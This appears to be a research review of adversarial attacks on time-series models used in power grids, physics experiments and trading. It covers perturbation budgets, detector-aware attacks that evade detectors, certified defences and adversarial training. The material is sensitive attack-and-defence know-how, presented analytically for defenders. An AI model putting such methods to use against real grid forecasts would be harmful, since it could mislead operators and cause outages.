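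The attacks altered the latest and usually most influential readings first, so raising the share from 25% to 100% added mostly less influential ones. If an attacker could alter only older readings, the damage might change quite differently as the share grew. Error also increased sevenfold when the input grew from 128 to 512 readings, but the attacker could alter half the readings in both cases, so the number open to attack rose from 64 to 256. A test that held this number at 64 would show how much of the increase came from the longer input itself.

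Larger versions of the models were generally more vulnerable to PGD, though not to SimBA. The exception was TimesFM, whose 500-million-parameter version had a smaller relative increase in error than its 200-million-parameter version. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the larger version was less accurate before the attack, which would make any added error proportionally smaller.

### Load forecasts with a budget in degrees

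In the earlier paper *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) trained neural networks to forecast Switzerland's electricity demand from past demand, the calendar and temperature forecasts for the major cities. The attacker could alter only the temperatures, which grid operators often obtain from outside weather services. The budget was the maximum change to each temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, which an engineer can interpret directly.

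When temperature changes were limited to 1°F (0.56 °C), some demand forecasts changed by more than 500 MW. With a 5°F limit, some errors exceeded 1,200 MW. Demand in the study ranged from about 6,500 to 9,500 MW, so 500 MW was between 5% and 8% of the total. If 500 and 1,200 MW are close to the actual peaks, five times the budget produced only about 2.4 times the error. Error therefore grew fastest at small budgets, where the altered temperatures are hardest to tell from an ordinary forecasting error.

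Neither attack needed the model's parameters. In the first, the attacker trained a substitute model, and in the second, the attacker estimated gradients by querying the real one. With a 4°F budget, the average error of three types of network rose from 1.5–1.7% to 9–13%. The substitute had the same training data as the real model, which probably made the first attack look more effective than it would be without that data.

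Chen and colleagues also simulated how the grid operator would respond to the false forecasts. Over ten weeks, attacks that altered temperatures by up to 4°F to lower the forecast forced the operator to cut off some customers on 19 days when the attacker used the substitute model and on 22 days when the attacker used queries. The simulated grid had only seven generators and kept a reserve of 3% of forecast demand, or roughly 200 to 300 MW. A 500 MW error would exceed that reserve, while the usual error of a clean forecast would not. With a larger reserve, the same forecast errors could have caused far fewer blackouts.

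The evidence that the attack would go unnoticed is much weaker. Chen and colleagues plotted the temperatures before and after the attack and judged that they looked similar enough to avoid an operator's attention. They did not run a detector, and an operator who compared the temperatures with those from a second weather service might notice a 5°F difference. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up study, applied the attack to two standard test grids and limited how many local forecasts the attacker could corrupt.

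#### Altering only a few weather readings

In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) kept the size of each change fixed and varied the number of changes. Their two models, an LSTM and a CNN-LSTM, forecast the hourly demand of American homes and businesses from the previous 72 hours of data. At each iteration, the sparse attack altered the weather entries with the largest gradients. The table gives the increase in squared error, averaged over seven building types.

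| Attack | LSTM | CNN-LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Sparse, 10 entries | 0.97 | 1.74 |
| Sparse, 50 entries | 1.87 | 2.74 |
| Sparse, 100 entries | 2.18 | 2.91 |

For the LSTM, the first 10 entries added about 0.097 each to the error, the next 40 added 0.023 each, and the last 50 added 0.006 each. Chao and colleagues conclude that a small group of entries accounts for most of the vulnerability.

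However, the stated numbers of entries may be too low. The algorithm reselects the most influential entries at every iteration and keeps its earlier changes, so if the ranking shifts, an attack labelled "10 entries" can alter many more than 10. That would also help explain why the gains shrink, because the smallest setting might already reach most of the influential entries.

The comparison with PGD is also odd, because if PGD could alter every weather entry by as much as a sparse attack can, its best attack would be at least as strong as any sparse one. Either PGD could alter only a different set of entries, or it failed to find the stronger attacks.

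Chao and colleagues then used the forecasts to plan how a damaged local grid would restore power after a blackout. In one of the grid's four sections, altering four entries made the plan fail and left 81% of the demand without power. Another section withstood every attack. The failures depended on timing as much as on the size of the error. In the first stage of the restoration, the worst-affected section could handle an error of 21 kW. In the second stage, an error of 22 kW on a load of 2,844 kW made the plan fail because the section's generators could no longer change their output quickly enough.

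A curve of forecast error against budget would show almost no difference between those two stages. Operators therefore also need a curve of the outcome they care about, such as unserved demand, which may stay at zero over a range of budgets and then jump.

### Classifier attacks at one budget

*GENADA*, from August 2026, trains a neural network to produce a perturbation in one pass, which is faster than computing gradients for each new series. The experiments use three two-class datasets and an L-infinity budget of 0.3 to 0.4 on normalised data. In its standard form, the attack changes every reading by exactly the budget. If the normalised series have a standard deviation of 1, the L2 norm of the perturbation is 30% to 40% of the L2 norm of the series' variation around its mean.

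At this budget, the attacks changed between 6% and 99% of predictions, depending on the attack, the dataset and the classifier. On one household power dataset, the ordinary iterative attack changed only 11% of an LSTM classifier's predictions, while the one-step attack changed 36% and the iterative version of GENADA changed 67%, so the classifier looked fairly robust only under the ordinary iterative attack.

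The paper includes no detection test, though it proposes training against a detector as future work. It notes that GENADA's perturbations look smoother than those of the iterative attack in some cases and are more noticeable in others. The experiments show that the attack is fast and often effective, but without detection rates or results at smaller budgets, we can't tell whether an operator would notice it.

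### Damage and detection on the same inputs

Detectors for this kind of attack go back to at least 2020, when Abdu-Aguye and colleagues treated altered series as outliers. *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the outlier method detected one-step and iterative gradient attacks with an accuracy of up to 97%. Accuracy counts missed attacks and false alarms together, so in a test with equal numbers of clean and altered series, 97% could mean that the detector missed 6% of attacks and raised no false alarms, or that it caught every attack and flagged 6% of clean series. In the second case, a detector that checked a new clean series every hour would raise more than one false alarm a day on average.

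#### An attack that takes the detector into account

Sokerin and colleagues measured how well attacks succeeded and how well they were concealed on the same series. They used six datasets and four types of classifier, and for each classifier they trained a detector of the same type to tell clean series from altered ones. They first trained each detector on strong attacks. Whenever it became more than 90% accurate, they weakened the attack by a fifth and trained the detector again.

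In this training, Sokerin and colleagues usually weakened the attacks in five to eight steps, to between a third and a sixth of their original strength, and the detectors were still at least 85% accurate. At least within that range, a smaller budget alone did not make these attacks hard to detect.

They then compared an ordinary iterative attack with versions of it that also tried to lower the detector's score, and with the smooth attack by Pialla and colleagues. The table's two measures, "success" and "concealment", run from 0 to 1, and each is 1 minus an F1 score. An F1 score combines the share of positives a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. Success uses the classifier's F1 score on the altered series, and concealment uses the detector's.

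| Attack | Success | Concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary iterative attack | 0.861 | 0.239 |
| Smooth attack | 0.618 | 0.641 |
| Detector-aware, harmonic version | 0.819 | 0.800 |
| Detector-aware, sum version | 0.744 | 0.878 |

The detector-aware attacks were slightly less successful but much harder to detect. The scoring can't explain a change this large. On a test with equal numbers of clean and altered series, a detector with the F1 score implied by the last row would catch fewer than one attack in seven, whatever its false alarm rate.

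The score for the ordinary attack is harder to interpret. A concealment of 0.239 could come from a detector that catches 61% of attacks with no false alarms, or from one that catches 92% but also flags half of all clean series. Even a useless detector that flags everything would give a concealment of only 0.33. Operators would regard these detectors very differently, so a detection rate needs to be reported with a false alarm rate.

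The experiment also does not examine the role of the budget. Sokerin and colleagues tried several step sizes and numbers of iterations and reported the combination that best balanced success and concealment. They excluded most attacks of fewer than 40 iterations because the detector missed very small changes, so these attacks would have seemed well concealed simply because they were small. The printed update for the iterative attack has no clipping step, so 40 iterations could move a reading by 0.2 to 2.0, depending on the step size. The table may therefore compare perturbations of different sizes.

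The detectors that scored the attacks were the same ones the attacks were designed to evade. A different type of detector, or one trained on the new attacks, might have caught more of them. The method worked poorly with SimBA, whose random changes gave the detectors no clear pattern to learn.

#### A detector for pretrained forecasters

*Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, from December 2025, tests a detector that needs no examples of attacks. It splits the input into shorter series, for example the odd-numbered and even-numbered readings, and runs the forecasting model on each. Clean data should give similar forecasts. An attacker fits the perturbation to the full series, so its effect tends to weaken when half the readings are missing, and the forecasts differ.

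The experiments cover three forecasting models and three energy datasets. A black-box attack raised the mean absolute error by between 16% and 175%. In the main tests, the detector missed between 0% and 8.7% of the altered series and flagged between 0% and 7.2% of the clean ones. A further test used stronger attacks on TimesFM, with the same perturbation scale of 0.2 and a false alarm rate of 3.9%:

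| Attack | Increase in mean absolute error | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 65% | 1% |
| One-step gradient | 108% | 0% |
| Iterative gradient | 153% | 0% |
| PGD | 159% | 1% |

Damage more than doubled from the first row to the last, while detection hardly changed. Damage and detectability can therefore vary separately, even at the same budget.

The 159% increase is small compared with the result of Zhang and colleagues, whose PGD attack raised TimesFM's error on electricity data by 27 times its clean value. The two studies used different model versions, data and budgets, and the attacker's goal probably matters as well. In the detection study, PGD tried to push every forecast to zero. The published scores imply that the demand data had a variance of about 0.80, so a constant forecast at the data's average would have a mean squared error of the same size. If zero was close to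 that average, as it is for standardised data, the attack had little room to do more harm than the 0.67 it achieved, whereas an untargeted attack has no such limit.

The false alarm rates were about twice as high as intended. The detector's threshold was the second-lowest similarity score among the clean series set aside for calibration. With 69 calibration series, for example, one falls below the threshold, so the intended rate in the paper is 1 in 69, or 1.4%. But a new clean series has a 2 in 70 chance, or 2.9%, of scoring below the second-lowest of 69 others. Across the 15 main tests, the intended rate averaged 1.1% and the observed rate 2.3%, which fits this explanation well.

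Tightening the threshold reduced missed attacks but increased false alarms. In one test on transformer temperatures, with about 103 clean and 103 altered series, the detector missed nine attacks and raised two false alarms. With a stricter threshold, it missed three attacks and raised six false alarms. Differences of one or two series mean little in samples of this size. Even when the detector missed none of about 100 attacks, the true miss rate could be as high as 3%.

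Three of the nine missed attacks in that test made the forecast slightly more accurate. On another dataset, one missed attack tripled the forecast's error. The study could separate the harmful misses from the harmless ones only because it measured damage and detection on the same series.

The detector has not yet been tested against an attack that takes it into account. The paper calls one attack adaptive, but that attack altered only 40% of the readings instead of all of them and did not try to make the shorter forecasts agree. The detector missed 1.0% of these attacks and 1.9% of the ordinary ones, a difference of about one series. The paper argues that random choices, such as how to split the input, would make the detector hard to fool. There is reason for caution, because Sokerin and colleagues' detectors did much better against attacks that ignored them than against attacks that took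 them into account.

### What a budget sweep should report

Testing at a single budget can't show whether a model fails gradually or suddenly. A sweep should start low enough that the attack does almost no harm and continue until the damage levels off or any reasonable check would detect the attack. Fink and colleagues' CERN tests were a small sweep that halved and doubled a budget based on measured noise. Papers should report results separately for each ε, with its unit, so that an operator can look up the budget that suits a particular sensor.

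Each point also needs a comparison with random noise of the same size, because a large enough change will spoil a forecast even if it is not optimised. If Zhang and colleagues measured their budgets in standard deviations, a perturbation that moved every reading by ε = 1 would be as large as the typical variation in the data. They report no noise baseline, so random noise may have been enough to cause some of the damage at their largest budgets.

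Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, included a noise baseline, with perturbations scaled to 2% of each dataset's mean. On one set of transformer data, their attack raised the squared error of a forecaster based on GPT-4 from 0.071 to 0.083, and noise raised it to 0.076. The increase from noise was about 40% of the increase from the attack. For another model, Time-LLM, noise raised the squared error from 0.089 to 0.102, more than the attack, which raised it to 0.099, though the attack did more harm by mean absolute error.

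Comparing an attack with random noise of "the same size" requires specifying a norm. Liu and colleagues used Gaussian noise, which will almost always contain at least one change larger than 2ε if it has the same L2 norm as an attack that moves all 96 readings by ε. A fairer baseline for an L-infinity attack moves each reading up or down by exactly ε at random, which matches the attack in every norm. Researchers should repeat this many times, since a single draw may be unusually harmful or harmless.

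Researchers should measure detection rates using a check with a fixed false alarm rate, which they set on one group of clean series and confirm on another. The four-reading temperature forecaster shows what the full result might look like. Suppose a check compares the latest hourly change in temperature with its expected value, the difference normally has a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the operator accepts a false alarm rate of 1%. The attacker can use the zigzag, which does the most damage for its size, or add the same offset to all four readings.

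| ε (°C) | Zigzag: shift in forecast (°C) | Zigzag: chance of detection | Random signs: typical shift (°C) | Offset: shift (°C) | Offset: chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 2% | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 6% | 0.63 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.80 | 28% | 1.26 | 1.00 | 1% |
| 2 | 3.60 | 92% | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1% |

The zigzag is only 1.4 times as harmful as typical random changes, because this forecaster depends heavily on one reading. Multiplying the zigzag's shift by its chance of escaping detection gives the average undetected damage. This average rises from 0.44 °C at the smallest budget to 1.29 °C at ε = 1, then falls to 0.28 °C at ε = 2.

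The offset doesn't alter the latest hourly change, so the check on that change flags it no more often than clean data, while the offset's damage keeps growing with ε. An operator who saw only the zigzag's results might wrongly dismiss attacks larger than 1 °C. Finding the worst undetected damage at each budget requires an attacker who knows the check, as Urbina and colleagues assume.

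## What robustness inside a norm ball shows about security

Researchers often present a model's robustness to norm-bounded attacks as evidence that it is secure. They argue that a real attacker must keep changes small and that a norm measures the relevant kind of smallness, so a model that gives the right answer throughout the norm ball is safer.

Robustness inside a norm ball may or may not imply security, depending on how the ball compares with the *realistic set*, which contains every change a real attacker is able and willing to make. If the ball contains the realistic set, a model that withstands every change in the ball also withstands the attacker. If the realistic set contains the ball, the attacker can cause any failure in the ball. Often neither set contains the other. For example, someone who warms a thermometer by hand can raise its readings by 5 °C but can't make them zigzag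 from one second to the next. An L-infinity ball of radius 0.5 °C excludes the 5 °C rise but includes zigzags of up to 0.5 °C.

### Attackers who don't need small changes

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could distinguish from the original. They found no compelling example. They did find examples for attackers with more freedom:

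| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given original with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| A given original with any change that preserves its content | A pirated boxing broadcast that must get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine | A disguise that must fool a face recognition camera without alerting the guards |
| Any input that carries a certain payload | Spam or malware |
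| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Many of these attackers could succeed with an obvious change, although a subtle one would let them deny the attack or continue it for longer. Papers on small perturbations often use the example of an attacker who alters a stop sign slightly to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. The equivalent for a time series is to unplug the sensor. An attacker who wants to distort a single day's electricity purchase may not care if the operator discovers the fault the next morning.

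An attacker might not need to alter any inputs. If a model is wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs, an attacker can submit genuine inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences against small perturbations reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, which makes such errors easier to find. In a dissenting section of the paper, Goodfellow, one of its authors, argued that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find and repeat them, and that the choice of defence should depend on how often attackers are present. In his example from image recognition, one defence was preferable, despite its lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from attackers.

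The case against small budgets is weaker for some time series than for images. An industrial operator may run a residual check on every reading, and an attacker who triggers it may lose access before doing any harm. The attacker therefore has to limit the size of the changes, but the check sets that limit, rather than a norm that a researcher chose in advance.

An attacker who has to preserve something about the input may still be free to make changes with a large norm. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on a handwritten-digit classifier with a defence that nobody had broken for L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. They altered only background pixels, so the digits stayed readable, and the classifier misclassified every altered image. Increasing ε would not solve the problem, because a ball large enough to include these changes would also include images of other digits. Similarly, breathing can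 make a whole heart trace drift up and down, which is a large change in any norm but leaves the rhythm clear. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) note in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* that researchers dispute whether these norms are meaningful outside images, or even for images.

### What failure inside the ball implies

Carlini and colleagues accept that the norm-bounded threat model is "highly limited", but defend it because it is precise. If researchers claim that no change with an L2 norm below 1.5 can fool their model, a single counterexample refutes the claim. An attack that uses a larger change or another norm may reveal something useful about the model, but it doesn't refute the claim. Time series papers lose much of this precision when they leave the unit of ε unclear.

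Carlini and colleagues also argue that robustness in the ball does not imply robustness to realistic threats, although failure in the ball "almost certainly" implies failure under them. The inference from failure is sound when the attacker can make every change in the ball, as someone who uploads an image file can. It is less reliable for a time series, because the ball may contain inputs that no signal could produce.

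The CERN classifier failed on some realistic inputs, as Carlini and his co-authors would predict, but most of its failures in the naive norm ball around its normalised input were artefacts.

A model whose only weakness is to a constant offset could fail every test in the ball and never fail in operation, because z-normalisation always removes the offset. Failure in the ball is therefore a good reason to attack the complete system, but it doesn't show how vulnerable that system is.

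A wrong label on one window may also do no harm. CERN's operators look at the classifier's output over a whole scan, so Fink and colleagues searched for a single perturbation that would mislead the classifier on a series of overlapping windows. In their one example, it changed the label from "channeling" to "partial well" on every window they targeted. A lasting error is therefore possible under their noise limits, but one example can't show how common such errors are.

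### Attackers with limited access or money

An attacker may be able to make large changes, but only to a few sensors. Liu, Park and colleagues tested this limit on a model that forecasts ten related electricity series. The attacker wanted to distort the forecast for one series and could alter only the others. The forecast's error, measured by weighted quantile loss, was 0.285 without an attack. It rose to 0.341 when the attacker altered one other series, 0.577 with five and 0.828 with all nine. The increase with all nine was almost ten times the increase with one, so a test that allowed changes to all nine would overstate the harm from an attacker with access to one. On road traffic data, altering one or three series under the same attack slightly improved the forecasts.

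Money can also be the main limit on an attacker. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020) attacked models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The models' input is a minute of data from the order book, the public list of offers to buy and sell. Anyone can change this input by placing an order. In the paper's simulation, each false order stayed on the book until a trade took place at its price.

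The attacker could place orders worth up to $100,000 in total. This limit resembles an L1 budget because it adds up the number of shares in each order, weighted by price. But it limits the orders, not the model's input, and orders of the same value can change the input by very different amounts. At the time, about $24,000 would have bought roughly 2,700 Ford shares but only about 130 Nvidia shares.

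For Ford stock, adversarial orders worth an average of about $24,000 reduced a neural network's accuracy from 36.6% to 7.2%. These orders made up 0.4% of the shares on the book. Random orders worth over $2 million reduced accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. The attack was much less effective on Nvidia stock, where it reduced the same type of network's accuracy by 8.1 points. Orders must be for whole shares, so an attacker can make only coarse changes when shares are expensive and few are on offer.

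Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that this attacker is unrealistic, because it knows the model, the correct answer and the whole minute of data before placing its first order. They therefore tested an attacker who prepares one fixed sequence of orders using old data and a substitute model. On Ford data, these sequences produced the attacker's chosen wrong prediction in 9.5% to 40.5% of the cases that the models would otherwise have classified correctly. The model that had best resisted the direct attack on the same data was the easiest to fool this way, so it had appeared robust because the direct attack searched poorly.

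The models were only slightly better than guessing, which would give 33.3%, and the simulation did not include other traders' reactions to the false orders, so the study is more useful as an example of how to define a budget than as an estimate of the danger to real trading firms. Some of the attacks resembled *spoofing*, in which a trader places orders to create a false impression of supply or demand. Spoofing is illegal in the United States, so a real attacker would risk prosecution, which a norm can't represent.

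Sheatsley and colleagues added computing time to the usual norm budgets when they compared 576 attacks on seven datasets. The best attack depended heavily on the data, the threat model and whether the defender had trained the model on attacked inputs. A model that withstands the best attack under one budget may therefore be vulnerable to a different attack under another.

### What a certificate adds

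A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a certain radius changes the output, or changes it by more than a stated amount. It therefore rules out failures within that radius that a test attack might have missed. But the radius is usually a norm bound, so the proof applies to a real attacker only if the attacker stays within it.

The most widely applicable method is *randomised smoothing*. The operator makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise to each, runs the model on them and combines the outputs. An attacker who shifts the input by much less than the typical size of the noise barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so the combined output can't change much. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that this works for any classifier without modification.

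For a classifier, the certified L2 radius is

r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is the share of noisy copies that receive the most common label, p₂ is the share that receive the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. In practice, the operator estimates both shares from a sample and allows for sampling error. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. For a window of 100 readings, that is enough to cover a change of 0.064 to every reading.

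A robustness certificate does not show that the label is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, give the example of a useless classifier that always returns the same label and so gets a certificate for every input. They also point out that an altered input can be certified too, so a certificate doesn't rule out tampering.

A certificate is still informative when the input has been altered. If its radius is 0.64, any original input within that distance of the altered one would have received the same label, so the attacker can have changed the label only by altering the input by more than 0.64. The operator can use this if they have a separate reason to think that larger changes are impossible or that a check would catch them.

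Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other precautions, and that certificates could become "security theater". They acknowledge the opposing view that partial protection is better than none. Their concern is plausible, but they support it with an analogy to privacy guarantees rather than a study of people who use certified models.

#### Smoothing a forecaster

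Smoothing can also apply to numerical outputs. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) replaces a model's prediction with its average over noisy copies and certifies how far that average can move. The guarantee is centred on the model's own prediction, which the operator can compute immediately. It does not limit the distance from the true value, which is not yet known, so a certified demand forecast can be stable but badly wrong.

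Liu, Park and colleagues smooth a model that predicts a probability distribution for several series. Let G(r) be the smoothed probability that every series stays at or below the values in r, and let G_δ(r) be the same probability after an attack. They prove that for every r,

|G(r) − G_δ(r)| ≤ (√d/σ)·‖δ‖₂,

where d is the number of series and ‖δ‖₂ is the L2 norm of all the changes. Probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing once ‖δ‖₂ reaches σ/√d. With ten series, that happens at 0.32σ.

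This bound is looser than necessary. For any probability averaged over Gaussian noise, the largest possible change is 2Φ(‖δ‖₂/2σ) − 1, however many series there are. When ‖δ‖₂ = 0.32σ, this gives 0.13 instead of 1. For example, if a smoothed forecast gives a 5% chance that demand will exceed the available supply, an attack of this size can't raise that chance above about 18%. Neither bound limits the change in the average forecast, because an attacker might move a small probability to a very high demand.

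The theorem assumes noise of the same size on every reading, but Liu and colleagues used noise proportional to each reading in their experiments, so the guarantee does not cover the forecasters they tested. The table shows the error scores on the electricity data under their deterministic attack. "Adversarial training" here means training the forecaster against a simulated attacker that adapts to it.

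| Other series altered | No defence | Training on noisy data | Noisy training and smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.285 | 0.229 | 0.218 | 0.215 |
| 1 | 0.341 | 0.295 | 0.283 | 0.299 |
| 5 | 0.577 | 0.555 | 0.556 | 0.527 |
| 9 | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.750 |

Smoothing did not reduce accuracy on clean data, though most of the improvement on that data came from training on noisy data. Smoothing gave no protection when the attacker could alter all the other series. Adversarial training helped a little in that case and much more on the road traffic data, where it reduced the score under the strongest version of the attack from 0.464 to 0.197, compared with 0.424 for smoothing.

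#### A certificate under dynamic time warping

To certify anomaly detectors, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues run the detector on 1,000 noisy copies of each window and use the median anomaly score, because a few extreme scores can distort an average. If an attacker's change has an L2 norm of at most r, the new median must lie between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) percentiles of the original scores. For r = σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If the 16th percentile is still above the alarm threshold, no change of that size or smaller can hide the anomaly. They estimate the percentiles from a sample, so they set each bound's confidence level at 99.9%.

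They then convert the L2 radius r into a radius e in dynamic time warping distance:

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M if r is larger than R, and 0 otherwise.

R is an upper limit on the L2 norm of the changes that time shifts alone could cause, and M is the largest such change at a single time step. In the earlier household load example, R is 3.46 kW and M is 2 kW, so an L2 radius of 4 kW gives a warping radius of only 0.83 kW.

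The experiments combined three detectors with eight datasets, using windows of 50 readings and noise with σ = 0.5. The mean certified radius ranged from 0.011 to 0.351, and the share of windows with any certificate ranged from 11% to nearly 100%. Even the largest mean radius guarantees protection only against a change of about 0.05 to every reading in a single-channel window.

Smoothing lowered the F1 score in 11 of the 24 combinations. One detector's score fell from 0.911 to 0.706 on spacecraft data but rose from 0.794 to 0.961 on another dataset. On credit card data, the same detector's score fell from 0.192 to 0.003 while 99.86% of windows received a certificate, which makes it close to the useless constant classifier that Cullen and colleagues describe.

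More noise usually gives a larger certified radius but eventually harms detection. On server data, raising the noise level σ from 1 to 2 increased the mean radius from 0.121 to 0.456 but reduced the F1 score from 0.673 to 0.315. Choosing between these noise levels by radius alone would therefore select the worse detector.

### Whether a defence carries over

A model that is robust to every change within an L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 is also robust within any smaller L-infinity ball, and to every change with an L1 or L2 norm of up to 0.1. The L1 and L2 guarantees are weak, because they cover a spike of 0.1 in one reading but not a spike of 0.2. Training on attacked data at one ε doesn't provide even these guarantees, since it only makes failures harder to find. Researchers therefore have to measure how robust the trained model is under other budgets and norms.

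Han (2025), in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, trained a classifier called InceptionTime on examples from projected gradient descent and tested it with six attacks on a standard archive of 128 datasets. Every attack could move each reading by at most 0.1. Robust accuracy rose under all six:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
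| One-step gradient sign | 0.486 | 0.579 |
| Basic iterative | 0.453 | 0.577 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.437 | 0.538 |
| Carlini and Wagner's | 0.446 | 0.520 |
| Smooth perturbations | 0.478 | 0.556 |
| SWAP, which aims for a narrow misclassification | 0.463 | 0.509 |

The benefit therefore extended to other attacks within the same ball, although it was smaller for those that differed most from the training attack. These results do not show whether it extends to larger budgets or other norms. The training may have covered only part of the ball. It used 40 attack steps, and if each was 0.0005, as in the test attack, the training perturbations changed each reading by only about 0.02.

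Adversarial training took 22 times as long as ordinary training and reduced accuracy on clean data from 0.823 to 0.807. Against whichever of the six attacks was most effective overall, it raised accuracy from 0.437 to 0.509. By Goodfellow's reasoning, the defence is worthwhile only if attacks are common enough. If all errors are equally harmful, the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss when more than about 18% of inputs come from an attacker. An operator who expects one attack a year would need another reason to use the defence, such as an attack causing far more harm than an ordinary error.

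Han also proposed a defence that needs less computation. It averages six models, five of which randomly alter their inputs. Its clean accuracy was higher, at 0.839, and its robust accuracy was at least 0.543 under each attack. But random changes can hide the gradient from a standard attack without removing the weakness. A fair test would include an attacker who averages the gradient over many random draws.

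Liu, Alpcan and colleagues recently tested changes that a norm describes badly. They attacked one anomaly detector with changes of up to 1.0 in warping distance, far larger than the detector's mean certified radius on any of the four datasets. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Dataset | No attack or defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, defence certified in a norm | Attack, defence certified in warping distance |
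|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSL (spacecraft) | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
| SMD (servers) | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| Water | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
| UCR-1 | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

The norm-certified defence helped on three datasets but was slightly worse than no defence on the spacecraft data. The better results in the last column must come from how each defence smooths the scores, such as by using a median or a step that removes noise. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues attribute them to certifying in warping distance, but calculating a certificate doesn't change the detector's answers, and their conversion certifies only series that already lie inside the L2 ball. Testing whether warping distance itself matters would require using it to train or design a detector, then comparing that detector with one that uses the same smoothing and an L2 budget.
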